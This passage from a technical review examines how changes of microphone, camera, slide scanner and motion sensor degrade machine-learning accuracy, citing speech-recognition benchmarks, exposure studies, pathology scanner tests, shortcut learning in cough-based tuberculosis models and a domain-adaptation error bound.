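Saini and colleagues built the FFASR benchmark because most public benchmarks use speech recorded close to the mouth. Fifteen people each read 80 sentences in an anechoic room, and the team kept the 889 recordings without mistakes or defects. They convolved these with simulated responses of 14 furnished rooms, with the talker about four metres from the microphone on average, and added one or two sources of noise. They grouped the resulting audio by signal-to-noise ratio into high (14 dB or more), mid (8 to 12 dB) and low (−2 to 6 dB). The same speakers appear in every condition. The test audio is new and private, so a system can't score well by having trained on it.

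The team tested 24 publicly released systems and gives these figures for the leading 15:

| Condition | Mean WER | Best system | Worst system | Average rise if the talker moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-field, no room | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% | not tested |
| Far-field, high SNR | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% | 1.3 points |
| Far-field, mid SNR | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% | 2.7 points |
| Far-field, low SNR | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% | 2.2 points |

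The systems scored within 1.6 points of one another on near-field speech, but at low SNR the gap between best and worst was almost 29 points. Compact versions of Whisper and of NVIDIA's recogniser Canary kept up with the others on near-field speech but fell furthest behind in noise. A buyer comparing systems on a close-microphone benchmark could not tell which ones would do badly in noise.

A moving talker reduces accuracy only a little by comparison. Saini and colleagues found that the loss was largest at mid signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), although they had expected it to grow steadily as noise increased. They suggest that at low SNR the noise already causes most of the errors that movement would have caused.

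FFASR has several limitations:

- **Simulation.** Seven of the eight authors work for Treble Technologies, which sells the room simulator, so the company benefits if simulated rooms look like a good substitute for real ones. As a check, the team measured 44 responses in a real office and simulated the same ones. The mean WER was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones, so the simulator did not create the large loss, at least in that office. Some weaker systems differed more, by up to 12.7 points.
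- **Talkers.** There are only 15, reading prepared sentences, and 13 of them are not native speakers of English.
- **Single channel.** Each system receives the signal of one microphone, whereas many devices combine several. On the CHiME-3 tablet, Vincent and colleagues got a WER of 22.82% with one microphone and 11.25% with five, so a real smart speaker could do considerably better than these figures suggest.
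- **Closed systems.** The benchmark excludes commercial services, because testing them would mean sending the private audio to another company.

FFASR also can't separate the effect of distance from that of noise. The room, the distance and the noise all change between the near-field and high-SNR conditions. Distance and noise probably also change together from high to low SNR. The team fixed the talker's loudness and sorted the scenes by SNR afterwards, so the noisier groups are likely to contain more distant talkers.

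### Distance without noise

*Beyond Word Error Rate*, the study of live dictation mentioned earlier, separates them. It tests nine commercial services and two open models on recordings from VOiCES, a public collection made by replaying audiobook sentences in a room. The test has 100 sentences, each from a different speaker, in four versions: the original recording, and recordings from a far microphone in a quiet room, with a television on, and with several people talking (babble). The three far-microphone versions use the same microphone and room, so any difference between them comes from the background sound.

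| Version | Lowest WER of the 11 systems | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 2.1% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Far microphone, quiet room | 4.2% | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| Far microphone, television | 10.3% | 19.4% | 50.4% |
| Far microphone, babble | 38.7% | 66.6% | 94.9% |

The far microphone alone added between 1.8 and 8.2 percentage points to the error rate, depending on the system. Some of this increase can come from software that processes the audio before it reaches the recogniser. With the far microphone, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 4.2% and a second installation of Whisper had 11.9%, although both had 2.1% on the original recordings. The second installation used a voice activity detector, a common way to reduce computation by discarding audio classified as silence. A developer who attributed the difference to the model would retrain the wrong component.

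One room and 100 sentences make a small test. The scores on the original recordings may also be unrealistically good because the audiobook sentences are public, and if so, some of the apparent loss in a new room is not due to the room. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recognisers for signs that they had learned the peculiarities of public benchmarks, such as writing a word that the testers had silenced in the audio. Most showed at least one sign.

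*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) tests the effect of reverberation without added noise. It runs five sizes of Whisper on 1,600 audiobook clips before and after convolving them with room impulse responses. The reported word error rate rises by 15.5 points for the smallest model, Whisper-tiny, and by 2.3 points for the largest, large-v3. These numbers are probably not word error rates. The figure for large-v3 on the clean clips is 29%, although only 3% of the characters are wrong. All ten values are whole multiples of 1/1,600, as they would be if they were the share of clips with at least one mistake.

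The character error rates look more plausible. They rise from 3.72% to 7.52% for Whisper-tiny, from 1.90% to 2.38% for the medium model and from 3.07% to 4.51% for large-v3. Goswami calls the rooms real, but the title of the collection they come from describes it as simulated, so these results also depend on a simulator.

Both tests suggest that, in a quiet room, distance and reverberation make large current recognisers get only a few more words in a hundred wrong. The 29.0% that Saini and colleagues report for their office recordings is much higher, but they give no SNR, so it is unclear how much of it comes from reverberation.

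### Adding noise

Even quiet noise can do more damage than most changes of microphone. Mathur and colleagues mixed recorded wind, laughter and rain with their USB microphone's speech at the fairly high SNR of 20 dB. They then compared a copy of DeepSpeech2 trained without noise with copies trained on each noise:

| Test condition | Trained without noise | Trained with the same noise |
|---|---|---|
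| No noise | 11.70% | 11.70% |
| Wind | 17.20% | 14.62% |
| Laughter | 22.14% | 14.52% |
| Rain | 30.32% | 21.63% |

Training the model on laughter removed about three quarters of the rise in error rate, so most of that rise came from the mismatch between training and test conditions. With rain, just over half of the rise remained after training. Models trained on noise also did not always perform well on clean speech. The copy trained on laughter had an error rate of 13.84% without noise, but the copy trained on rain had 19.07%, far worse than the copy trained on clean speech.

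Speech recognisers trained on several kinds of noise lose less accuracy in a new one. Vincent and colleagues trained models on three of their four locations and tested them in the fourth. The word error rate (WER) was 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than with a model trained on about the same amount of data from all four. They conclude that a mismatch between locations has little effect, which is fair for models trained in several locations but too strong for those trained in one. A model trained only on buses had a WER of 33.34% in cafés, ten points higher than a model trained in cafés. In most cases, the test location affected the WER more than the mismatch did. The model trained on all four locations had a WER of 32.75% on buses and 12.40% in streets.

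Current systems have trained on far more varied audio, but they still lose the most accuracy in noise. In the VOiCES recordings, turning on a television raised the median word error rate from 6.5% to 19.4%, and babble raised it to 66.6%. Babble is especially hard because it contains the same kinds of sounds as the speech the recogniser has to transcribe.

Ayllon and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume AI also found that accuracy depended on the type of background sound. They tested 40 open and commercial systems on clips from online videos in which the main speaker is in the foreground. Among the ten best systems, the WER ranged from 2.6% to 4.0% with music in the background and from 12.5% to 19.5% with noise such as traffic or a crowd. CrisperWhisper, the fine-tuned model that beat Whisper large-v3 on the leaderboard described earlier, got 7.33% with music and 57.20% with noise. The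 music and noise clips contain different speech, so not all of the difference is due to the background, but CrisperWhisper's almost eightfold gap is hard to explain by the speech alone.

SNR on its own is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. For the recogniser inside a voice-operated memory assistant, *REMORA* (2026) reports a WER of 5.70% on unaltered public recordings, and 7.24%, 9.29% and 10.58% with noise added at SNRs of 20, 10 and 5 dB. The last figure is about a quarter of the mean WER that Saini and colleagues found at −2 to 6 dB, in distant recordings that also had reverberation. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different recognisers and speech. But reverberation and noise together may well be harder than either alone, because reverberation fills the gaps between sounds and noise hides the weak consonants that remain.

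### Missing words and invented words

Whisper-base and Whisper-tiny, two small versions of Whisper, have error rates below 10% on clean speech, but at low SNR in FFASR their error rates were 117% and 137%. An error rate of 137% means that Whisper-tiny inserted at least 37 words for every 100 that people said. Saini and colleagues found repeated phrases and made-up sentences in the transcripts where the audio held only noise or very quiet speech. As described earlier, decoders that are guided by their own text carry this risk.

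Most recognisers fail in noise by leaving words out. With babble in the VOiCES recordings, insertions stayed at or below 7.3% of the words spoken for every system and setting. Deepgram's service omitted 93.5% of the words and OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper omitted 91.6%, and both inserted almost none. Google's Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 babble clips, and the study scored these as empty transcripts. On the other 33 clips its word error rate was 40.3%, close to that of the best system, so its overall rate of 81.7% mostly reflects the missing transcripts.

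WER is a misleading measure of these failures. An empty transcript scores 100%, which looks better than Whisper-tiny's 137%, and in this case it is safer, because a user can see that the text is missing. But a transcript with half its words left out may still read smoothly, and someone who wasn't present can't tell what is missing. Two systems with the same WER in noise can therefore need very different kinds of checking.

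### Real meetings

Conversation poses difficulties that read sentences don't, such as people talking over one another. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) compares seven recognisers, four of them commercial, on meeting audio in a clean and a noisy condition. WER ranged from 30.4% to 39.3% in the clean condition, and noise raised it by between 5.4 points (ElevenLabs' Scribe v2) and 18.6 points (Deepgram's Nova-3). With noise, all seven systems omitted more words and six inserted fewer. Omissions are also the main type of error for most of the systems on CHiME-6, a collection of dinner-party recordings.

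The error rate is high to begin with, so a poor score in a meeting room may not be due to the room's acoustics. Overlapping and unfinished sentences probably cause many of the errors, and the style of the reference transcript may too.

A better test would record each person with a close and a distant microphone at the same time, so that both capture the same conversation. CHiME-6 and two other collections, NOTSOFAR-1 and DiPCo, contain such pairs. But as *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) notes, the close microphones also pick up people nearby. Those voices may cause errors on the close recording, and the difference in error rate between the two recordings would then understate the effect of distance.

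### Which changes count as small

DARPA's claim was about small changes, so a large loss supports it only if the change would hardly bother a human listener. Where nobody has tested listeners on the same recordings, the best recogniser is a rough substitute, because any word it transcribes correctly must have been audible. In the VOiCES recordings with a television on, Zoom's service got 10.3% of words wrong, so at least half of the 50.4% that Deepgram got wrong must be due to Deepgram's system. Babble, in which several people talk over a distant speaker, is not a small change. The best system got 38.7% of words wrong with babble, and many of those words may have been inaudible to anyone.

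The Matrix Voice result passes the same test. The speech came from 15 cm away in a quiet room, and the copy of DeepSpeech2 trained on that device got about 87% of the words right. The other copies made about twice as many errors because they had not trained on that signal. This is the clearest case of the brittleness that DARPA described, although it involves a single device and a recogniser from before 2020. DARPA's description does not fit the other five microphones in that experiment or the forward-facing ones on the tablet.

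Moving to a far microphone in a quiet room causes an intermediate loss of accuracy. The median word error rate rises from 2.4% to 6.5%, or from one wrong word in 42 to one in 15. That hardly matters to someone setting a kitchen timer, but a doctor dictating notes would have nearly three times as many errors to find and correct.

The loss of accuracy depends as much on the recogniser as on the physical change. In the same room with the same microphone, turning on the television lowered the accuracy of Zoom's service by 2.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and Deepgram's by 40.3 points.

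## The same failure in cameras, medical scanners and motion sensors

Cameras, like microphones, alter what they record, so two cameras pointed at the same scene produce different files. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides image capture into four steps: light enters the camera, a sensor turns it into an electrical signal, software processes that signal, and the camera creates the image.

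### From light to image file

Three settings control how bright the picture is. Shutter speed is how long the sensor collects light, aperture is the size of the lens opening, and ISO is how much the camera amplifies the signal. Before any further processing, the value of one colour at one point in the image is roughly

v = g · (k · L · t / N² + n)

where L is the light from that point in the scene, t is the shutter time, N is the aperture's f-number (a higher number means a smaller opening), k is the sensor's sensitivity to that colour, n is noise and g is the gain set by the ISO. If v exceeds the highest value the file can hold, usually 255, the camera records 255.

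A slow shutter blurs moving objects, a wide aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, and a high ISO amplifies the noise along with the light. The camera's software then reduces noise, adjusts the colours to suit the lighting (white balance), sharpens edges and compresses the file, which usually discards fine detail. Manufacturers choose their own sensors and software, so k and the later processing differ between models. Most cameras set t, N and g automatically, so these can change with every photograph.

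Some of these differences are easy to reverse. If one sensor records 20% less blue than another, multiplying its blue values by 1.25 makes the two match. On a logarithmic scale this is a constant offset, like a microphone's fixed frequency response. Overexposure, however, removes detail. Suppose two patches of a white bird have values of 200 and 240. Doubling the exposure would make them 400 and 480, but the camera's maximum is 255, so it records 255 for both and no later correction can recover the difference.

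### Photographing known pictures again

Most robustness tests for image classifiers use software to add blur or noise to finished files. Baek and colleagues instead displayed 2,000 labelled photographs, covering 200 kinds of object, on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with different camera settings, with two ceiling lamps on or off. The data set, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. For the 1,000 photographs in the test half, they used 27 manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, plus five shots with auto exposure. By the formula above, the brightest combination lets through or amplifies about 160,000 times as much light as the darkest.

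The table gives the percentage of images that four classifiers labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Parameters | Original photographs | Auto exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

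With auto exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54 points and DINOv2-g lost 10, so the loss depends heavily on the model, as it does in speech recognition. With the best camera setting, ResNet-50 lost only 6 points, so the camera could capture most of what the classifier needed.

ResNet-50 did even worse with auto exposure than it did on average across the 27 settings, some of which made the picture almost unrecognisable. Auto exposure may therefore have worked badly in that room. For example, a light meter that averages a bright screen with dark surroundings will overexpose the screen. If the pictures did look good to people, which is the aim of auto exposure, the model's collapse would resemble the brittleness that DARPA described.

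Training on software distortions did not improve accuracy on real ones. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on images distorted by AugMix and DeepAugment raised its accuracy on a standard set of software-altered images from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES, which has real distortions.

### Changing the exposure instead of the model

If a better exposure recovers most of the lost accuracy, adjusting the camera may take less work than retraining the model. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Lens for choosing the camera settings. The camera photographs the same scene with several settings, and for each photograph the classifier assigns a probability to every possible label. Lens keeps the photograph on which the classifier is most confident, meaning the one whose top label has the highest probability, and discards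 the rest. This requires no labeled photographs or training.

To test Lens, the team built a second data set, ImageNet-ES-Diverse. Most real objects reflect light rather than emit it as a screen does, so the team printed 1,000 of the pictures and photographed the prints under six lighting conditions. Averaged over 12 classifiers, accuracy on these 192,000 images was 34.2% with auto exposure and 59.8% with Lens. On the earlier screen photographs, Lens raised accuracy from 59.8% to 85.6%.

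Capturing all 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds, which is too slow for a moving car. Using only the 18 settings with the fastest shutter speeds cuts this to 0.16 seconds. On the printed pictures, a version of EfficientNet-B0 was 39.6% accurate with all 27 settings, 31.4% with those 18, and 19.9% with auto exposure. Three methods that adapted the model to the new images instead of changing the camera settings reached at most 17.5%.

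### When the test set-up causes the loss

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (November 2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues repeated the printed-picture experiment with 20 of the 1,000 pictures. They used the same 27 manual settings but a different camera, and varied the print size and zoom. In the two small-print set-ups, they printed each pixel as one dot at 600 dots per inch, so a typical picture, 500 pixels wide, was 2.1 cm across. In the two large-print set-ups, it was 13 cm across.

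The table compares their results with the released photographs of the same 20 pictures, as average accuracy in percent over the 12 classifiers.

| Set-up | Auto exposure | Lens | Best exposure for each picture, chosen with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 28.4 | 49.0 | 74.6 |
| Small print | 53.9 | 52.3 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print | 86.3 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
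| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |

Printing the pictures larger raised accuracy with auto exposure by more than 25 points, although the lighting and the camera's exposure system stayed the same. Lens's 20-point advantage also disappeared. Lens still helped some weaker classifiers, such as ResNet-50 in three of the four new set-ups, but it made DINOv2-g worse in all four.

Yuan and colleagues could not determine why the released photographs are so much harder. Print size alone doesn't explain it, because the small-print set-up produced pictures of roughly the same size in pixels. The released auto-exposure shots are darker and blurrier than the new ones. The original camera may have measured the light over a whole white page and so underexposed the small picture in the middle. Poor printing or focus, the lighting and the camera model could also have contributed.

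Another of their results fits the underexposure explanation. On the released photographs, a single fixed exposure, chosen with hindsight and used for every picture and classifier, scored 51.5%, slightly more than Lens. In the new set-ups, the best fixed exposure was within about 1.3 points of auto exposure. Lens may therefore have mostly compensated for auto exposure that worked badly in one set-up.

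Twenty pictures are too few to show that auto exposure is better than Lens, since the differences in the new set-ups are at most 1.6 points. But the choice of pictures can't explain why a 20-point advantage vanished, because the comparison used the same pictures throughout. The team also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three lighting conditions. Auto exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%, but this is weak evidence that auto exposure is better because it comes from only four objects.

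Choosing the best exposure for each picture with hindsight still gained 8 to 25 points over auto exposure in the new set-ups. This probably overstates what a real controller could achieve, because it counts a picture as correct if the classifier gets any of 27 photographs right, and some of those successes will be luck. The classifier's confidence is an imperfect guide to the right photograph, since it can be high even when the classifier is wrong.

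The fall to 34.2% on the printed pictures therefore partly reflects how the team printed and photographed them, not just lighting and camera settings. The effects of how researchers stage a shift can be mistaken for the effects of the shift itself. The Matrix Voice microphone array's poor results at 15 cm from a loudspeaker may also be partly due to the test setup.

### The same tissue on different scanners

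To diagnose cancer, a laboratory cuts tissue into thin slices, stains them pink and purple and mounts them on glass slides. A scanner then turns each slide into a large digital image. The Camelyon17 task in WILDS, a 2021 collection of distribution-shift benchmarks, was an early test of how well models work at a new hospital. It trains a tumour detector on slides from some hospitals and tests it on slides from another. But the hospitals also differ in their patients and staining laboratories, so the test can't isolate the effect of the scanner.

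In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners from three manufacturers. They tested 14 pretrained models, 13 of them built for pathology. They trained small classifiers on top of each model, using slides from a separate American collection, to predict the tumour's grade and three markers that guide treatment.

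Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. ROC-AUC stayed largely the same across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. Suppose a classifier gives three tumours probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one scanner, and three healthy samples 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If a second scanner halves all six numbers, the ranking doesn't change and the ROC-AUC stays at 1. But a hospital that acts on probabilities above 0.5 would find all three tumours with the first scanner and none with the second. None of the 14 models was reliably robust to such shifts, and neither a model's size nor the amount of training data predicted how robust it was.

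In *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2023) found a shift of this kind in a prostate cancer detector. They trained it on 3,651 biopsies from one scanner and tested it on 1,161 slides from three other hospitals, each with a different scanner. They set the threshold to find 98.5% of cancers in a small sample from one of these hospitals, Karolinska in Stockholm. At Stavanger in Norway, the same threshold found only 51.8%. The detector still ranked the Stavanger slides almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.976, so a new threshold could have recovered many of the missed cancers, but choosing one requires labelled slides from Stavanger.

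As an alternative, the team scanned a glass slide with coloured patches whose true colours they had measured. The scan shows how the scanner distorts each colour, so software can reverse the distortion in every later image. After the team corrected the training and test images this way, the detector found 90.4% of the cancers at Stavanger. Adding another hospital would require one scan of the calibration slide and no labelled patient slides. The model would also stay unchanged, which matters where regulators must approve changes to medical software.

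Colour correction also improved cancer grading, as measured by Cohen's kappa, a score for agreement with pathologists where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Kappa rose from 0.35 to 0.74 at Karolinska and from 0.44 to 0.62 at Stavanger, but only from 0.42 to 0.45 at Aarhus in Denmark. Two pathologists grading the same slides typically reach 0.5 to 0.7. The pathologist who graded the training slides also graded the Karolinska slides, while local pathologists graded the others. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore come from graders applying different standards, a form of concept shift that colour correction cannot remove.

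One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the calibration slide, but the study also found that a neural network that recolours images did about as well as the calibration slide at Stavanger. The network did worse at Aarhus, where it had only 30 slides to learn from. An older software method reduced the ROC-AUC at Stavanger to 0.787.

The calibration slide can't correct for staining, which happens before the scan and may be the harder problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) tests seven pretrained models on slides of 46 tissue types, prepared with 13 staining procedures and digitised on seven scanners. Each model had to match a small image of tissue to the same location among 256 candidates from another scanner or with another stain. The models succeeded 75% to 98% of the time across scanners,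 but only 56% to 83% across stains. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difficulty of staining, because the differently stained slices come from neighbouring layers of tissue and don't contain exactly the same cells.

### From phone to watch

Phones and watches contain accelerometers, which measure acceleration along three axes, including the effect of gravity. Activity recognition uses these signals to tell, for example, walking from climbing stairs. A constant error is easy to find. If a motionless device reads 10.2 m/s² along one axis and −9.4 m/s² when turned upside down, their average, 0.4, is the sensor's error. Subtracting it from both readings leaves 9.8 and −9.8, the correct values for gravity.

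Replacing a phone with a watch usually also changes where the sensor sits on the body. *Human Activity Recognition using Deep Learning Models* (2021) finds significant differences between the two devices' signals and attributes them mainly to position, since people keep the phone in a pocket and wear the watch on the wrist. The watch records arm movements that the phone barely registers, and correcting for sensor error does not remove that difference.

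*HeteroWear* (2026) tests a pretraining method on this change, using WISDM, a public collection of phone and watch recordings. It reports macro-F1, which combines the share of an activity's instances that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, then averages the result over all activities. A perfect score is 1. The method raised macro-F1 from 0.491 to 0.556 when the model was trained on phone data and tested on watch data, and from 0.538 to 0.591 in the opposite direction. All four scores come from testing on a different device from the one used in training, so the increases measure the benefit of the method, not how much performance drops when the device changes.

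Another collection, HHAR, makes it easier to separate the effect of the device from the effect of its position. According to *SelfHAR* (2021), it has recordings from eight phones carried around the waist and four watches worn on the arms, with different sampling rates. The eight phones therefore differ in hardware but not much in position. In two tests on HHAR with devices left out of training, HeteroWear's method improved macro-F1 by 0.079 and 0.068.

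Models can handle different positions if their training data include them. *Advancing Location-Invariant and Device-Agnostic Motion Activity Recognition on Wearable Devices* (2024) describes a model trained on many devices and body positions, with an average F1 score of 95% across all positions. That score comes from different activities and recordings, so it isn't directly comparable with the WISDM results, but it suggests that the position problem can be overcome.

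### What calibration can restore

Calibration works when a device changes every measurement in a fixed, reversible way and engineers have a reference to compare the measurements with. They can calibrate a slide scanner against coloured patches and an accelerometer against gravity. For a microphone, the average of a few seconds of speech is a rough substitute for a reference. Calibration cannot restore information that the device did not record.

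| Sensor | Calibration can remove | Calibration cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Fixed frequency response | Sounds hidden by noise, or above half the sampling rate |
| Camera | Colour cast | Overexposed areas, or detail lost to blur |
| Slide scanner | Differences in colour | Detail finer than the scanner's resolution |
| Accelerometer | Constant error in a reading | Movements too fast for the sampling rate, or of another part of the body |

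The point in the system where engineers apply the correction also matters. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) plots the internal values that a pathology model computes for the same tissue on seven scanners. Each scanner's values form a cloud of points, and the clouds have similar shapes but differ mostly in position, as if each scanner had added a constant offset. The paper concludes that the model itself needs adapting, well below its final layers, rather than just having the offset subtracted.

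Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, apply a correction at that late stage without changing the model. They estimate the scanner's effect from other regions of the same slide. Their correction reduced the distance between a model's internal values for the same tissue on two scanners by 16% to 39%, so most of the difference remained. This is probably because a neural network is nonlinear, so a fixed change in colour affects its internal values differently for each kind of tissue. Ji and colleagues corrected the colours before the model processed the image, when the distortion was still simple.

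HeteroWear tests the effect of missing information by removing half of the motion sensor channels. A model trained from scratch kept 64.1% of its original macro-F1 on average, and a pretrained one kept 73.8%.

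## Why a small physical change can cause a large error

Suppose a clinic is developing a test that detects a disease from the sound of a cough. It records 95% of its patients on device A and 95% of its healthy volunteers on device B, with equal numbers in the two groups. Each device leaves a trace in the recording, such as a constant offset in some frequency bands, and a model that uses only this trace labels 95% of people correctly. It gets the same score on held-back recordings from the same clinic. At a second clinic that has only device A, the model labels everyone as having the disease, so it scores 50% if half of them have it. A model that used a real acoustic sign of the disease and was right 75% of the time at the first clinic would still score 75% at the second.

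The device's trace is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the task. The two devices may sound the same to a doctor, but switching to one of them lowers the model's score by 45 points.

Adding the acoustic sign to the model doesn't solve the problem. In the first clinic, the odds that a recording from device A comes from a patient are 19 to 1. A healthy-sounding cough divides those odds by three, assuming the sign is equally reliable on both devices. That leaves about 6 to 1, so "patient" is still the better guess. The sign never changes the best guess, so a rule that uses only the device is as accurate as any rule can be on that clinic's data.

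*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. In use, the classifier would see lesions before any doctor had marked them.

Speech recognition models are less likely to learn this kind of shortcut, because the microphone is rarely related to the words spoken. In medical diagnosis, the device can easily be correlated with illness, because hospitals differ in both their equipment and their patients. This is one reason to expect a change of device to reduce accuracy more in diagnosis than in transcription.

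### A cough test for tuberculosis

In *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in cough-based tests for tuberculosis. They used three public data sets: CODA, from which they took coughs recorded in Vietnam, Madagascar and Tanzania; TBscreen, from Nairobi; and a collection from two sites in Zambia. They trained models on one data set and tested them on the others. The models were either classical classifiers that used precomputed sound features or neural networks that used spectrograms.

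When trained and tested on the same data set, the best neural networks had a ROC-AUC of 0.76 on the Zambian data, 0.73 on TBscreen and 0.64 on CODA. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team used the same scores to choose each model's settings. Networks trained on TBscreen or CODA scored below 0.6 on other data sets, but the network trained on the Zambian data did better on some of them. The table compares the Zambian network with a simple model, also trained on Zambian data, that used nine facts such as age, HIV status, fever and weight loss, and no sound.

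| Tested on | Cough model, ROC-AUC | Clinical facts, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| TBscreen, spontaneous coughs | 0.63 | 0.65 (all participants) |
| TBscreen, coughs on request | 0.74 | not tested separately |
| CODA | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The 0.74 is weak evidence of success, because each device in that test recorded at most 38 people, only five or six of them without tuberculosis. Differences in how common the disease is can't alone explain the low scores elsewhere, because ROC-AUC compares one sick person with one healthy person at a time. Zhang and colleagues argue that differences between the populations don't fully explain them either, because the clinical model performed better on the same populations. That argument is convincing for CODA, where the gap is 0.08, but not for TBscreen, where it is 0.02.

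The team also passed the coughs through CLAP, a general-purpose audio model, and measured how far apart groups of recordings were in its internal values. The recordings clustered by data set and device, while coughs from people with and without tuberculosis in the same data set were often close together. This shows that the device's effect on the recordings was much easier to detect than the disease's effect. It doesn't prove that the tuberculosis models used the device, because CLAP wasn't trained to diagnose disease.

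Stronger evidence comes from model predictions on CODA, where each of the three countries used a different phone. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the best-performing entry from a public competition on this data set. Among people without tuberculosis, the average predicted probability of disease in a country rose by 1.20 percentage points for each additional percentage point of that country's participants who had it. A straight line with this slope accounted for 95% of the variation between countries (R² = 0.95). The share with tuberculosis was 16% in Tanzania and 48% in Madagascar, so the slope implies that people without the disease got an average probability about 38 points higher in Madagascar. For people with the disease, the slope was 1.30 and the R² was 0.89.

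A model that ignored the cough and gave everyone their country's rate would have a slope of 1. The steep slope among people without the disease is what a shortcut would produce, although with only three countries a high R² is easy to get by chance, and the countries differ in more than their phones. The team trained a second model after discarding frequencies above 8 kHz, cutting away the sound around each cough, and balancing the training data by country as well as by disease. Its slope was 0.33, but because the team made these changes together, the result doesn't show which one mattered.

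The Zambian data isolate the effect of the device better, because people coughed in front of a professional recorder and three phones at the same time. Models usually did worse on a device other than the one used in training. On audio from the professional recorder, models trained on a single phone had a ROC-AUC of 0.675 (Pixel 3a), 0.655 (Galaxy A12) and 0.725 (Galaxy A22), while a model trained on all three phones had 0.732. The improvement came from the variety of devices, because the three phones had recorded almost the same people and the improvement remained when the team reduced the number of recordings to match the single-phone tests.

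Training on several devices gained 0.047 over the average single phone but only 0.007 over the best one. Here it mainly protected against choosing a poor device, which is useful because a developer can't easily tell in advance which phone is best. The Galaxy A22, for example, was a better training device than the professional recorder. Zhang and colleagues also warn that extra devices help only if each one records sick and healthy people in similar proportions, and that they otherwise add new shortcuts.

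### Equal scores, different models

In the clinic example, the shortcut scored higher than the real sign of disease, but sometimes the two score the same. Suppose the first clinic had recorded every patient on device A and every healthy person on device B, and the acoustic sign in the cough were also always right. A model that used the device and a model that used the cough would both score 100% on held-back recordings from that clinic, so no test on its data could distinguish them. In the second clinic, the model that used the device would score 50% and the one that used the cough would score 100%.

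D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good scores on held-back data. Which model a developer gets may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was almost useless for predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

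The seed therefore changed the result by a few points, while pixelation lowered the average by 56. Underspecification explains why models that perform equally well before a shift can differ after it, but it explains little of the drop they shared in this experiment.

The same team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, leaving one type of camera out of the training data. ROC-AUC varied more between copies on the unseen camera than on the standard test set, and a statistical test indicated that this was not just because the unseen camera had fewer images (287 against 3,712). For two of the copies, the relationship between predicted probability and the actual rate of disease was nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. As with the slide scanners described earlier, a hospital that acts on a fixed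 threshold could find many more cases with one copy than with the other. A developer would need labelled images from the new camera to detect this difference, however many images from the old cameras were available.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known limit on how much error a shift can cause. It applies to models that give one of two answers, such as "patient" or "healthy". If h is the model, S the source domain and T the target domain, then

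error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

The first term on the right is the model's error in the source domain. The second is half the divergence between the domains, which depends on the inputs but not on their labels. Two models of the developer's chosen design may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model of that design could have.

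The proof is short. Let h* be the model with that smallest total. If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so

error_T(h) ≤ error_T(h*) + disagreement_T(h, h*)

By the definition of the divergence, h and h* disagree at most ½d(S,T) more often in the target domain than in the source domain. In the source domain they can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most error_S(h) + error_S(h*). Substituting these two limits into the inequality gives the bound, because the source and target errors of h* add up to λ.

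The clinic example gives numbers for each term, if the design allows any rule based on the device and the acoustic sign:

- **Source error** is 0.05 for the model that uses only the device.
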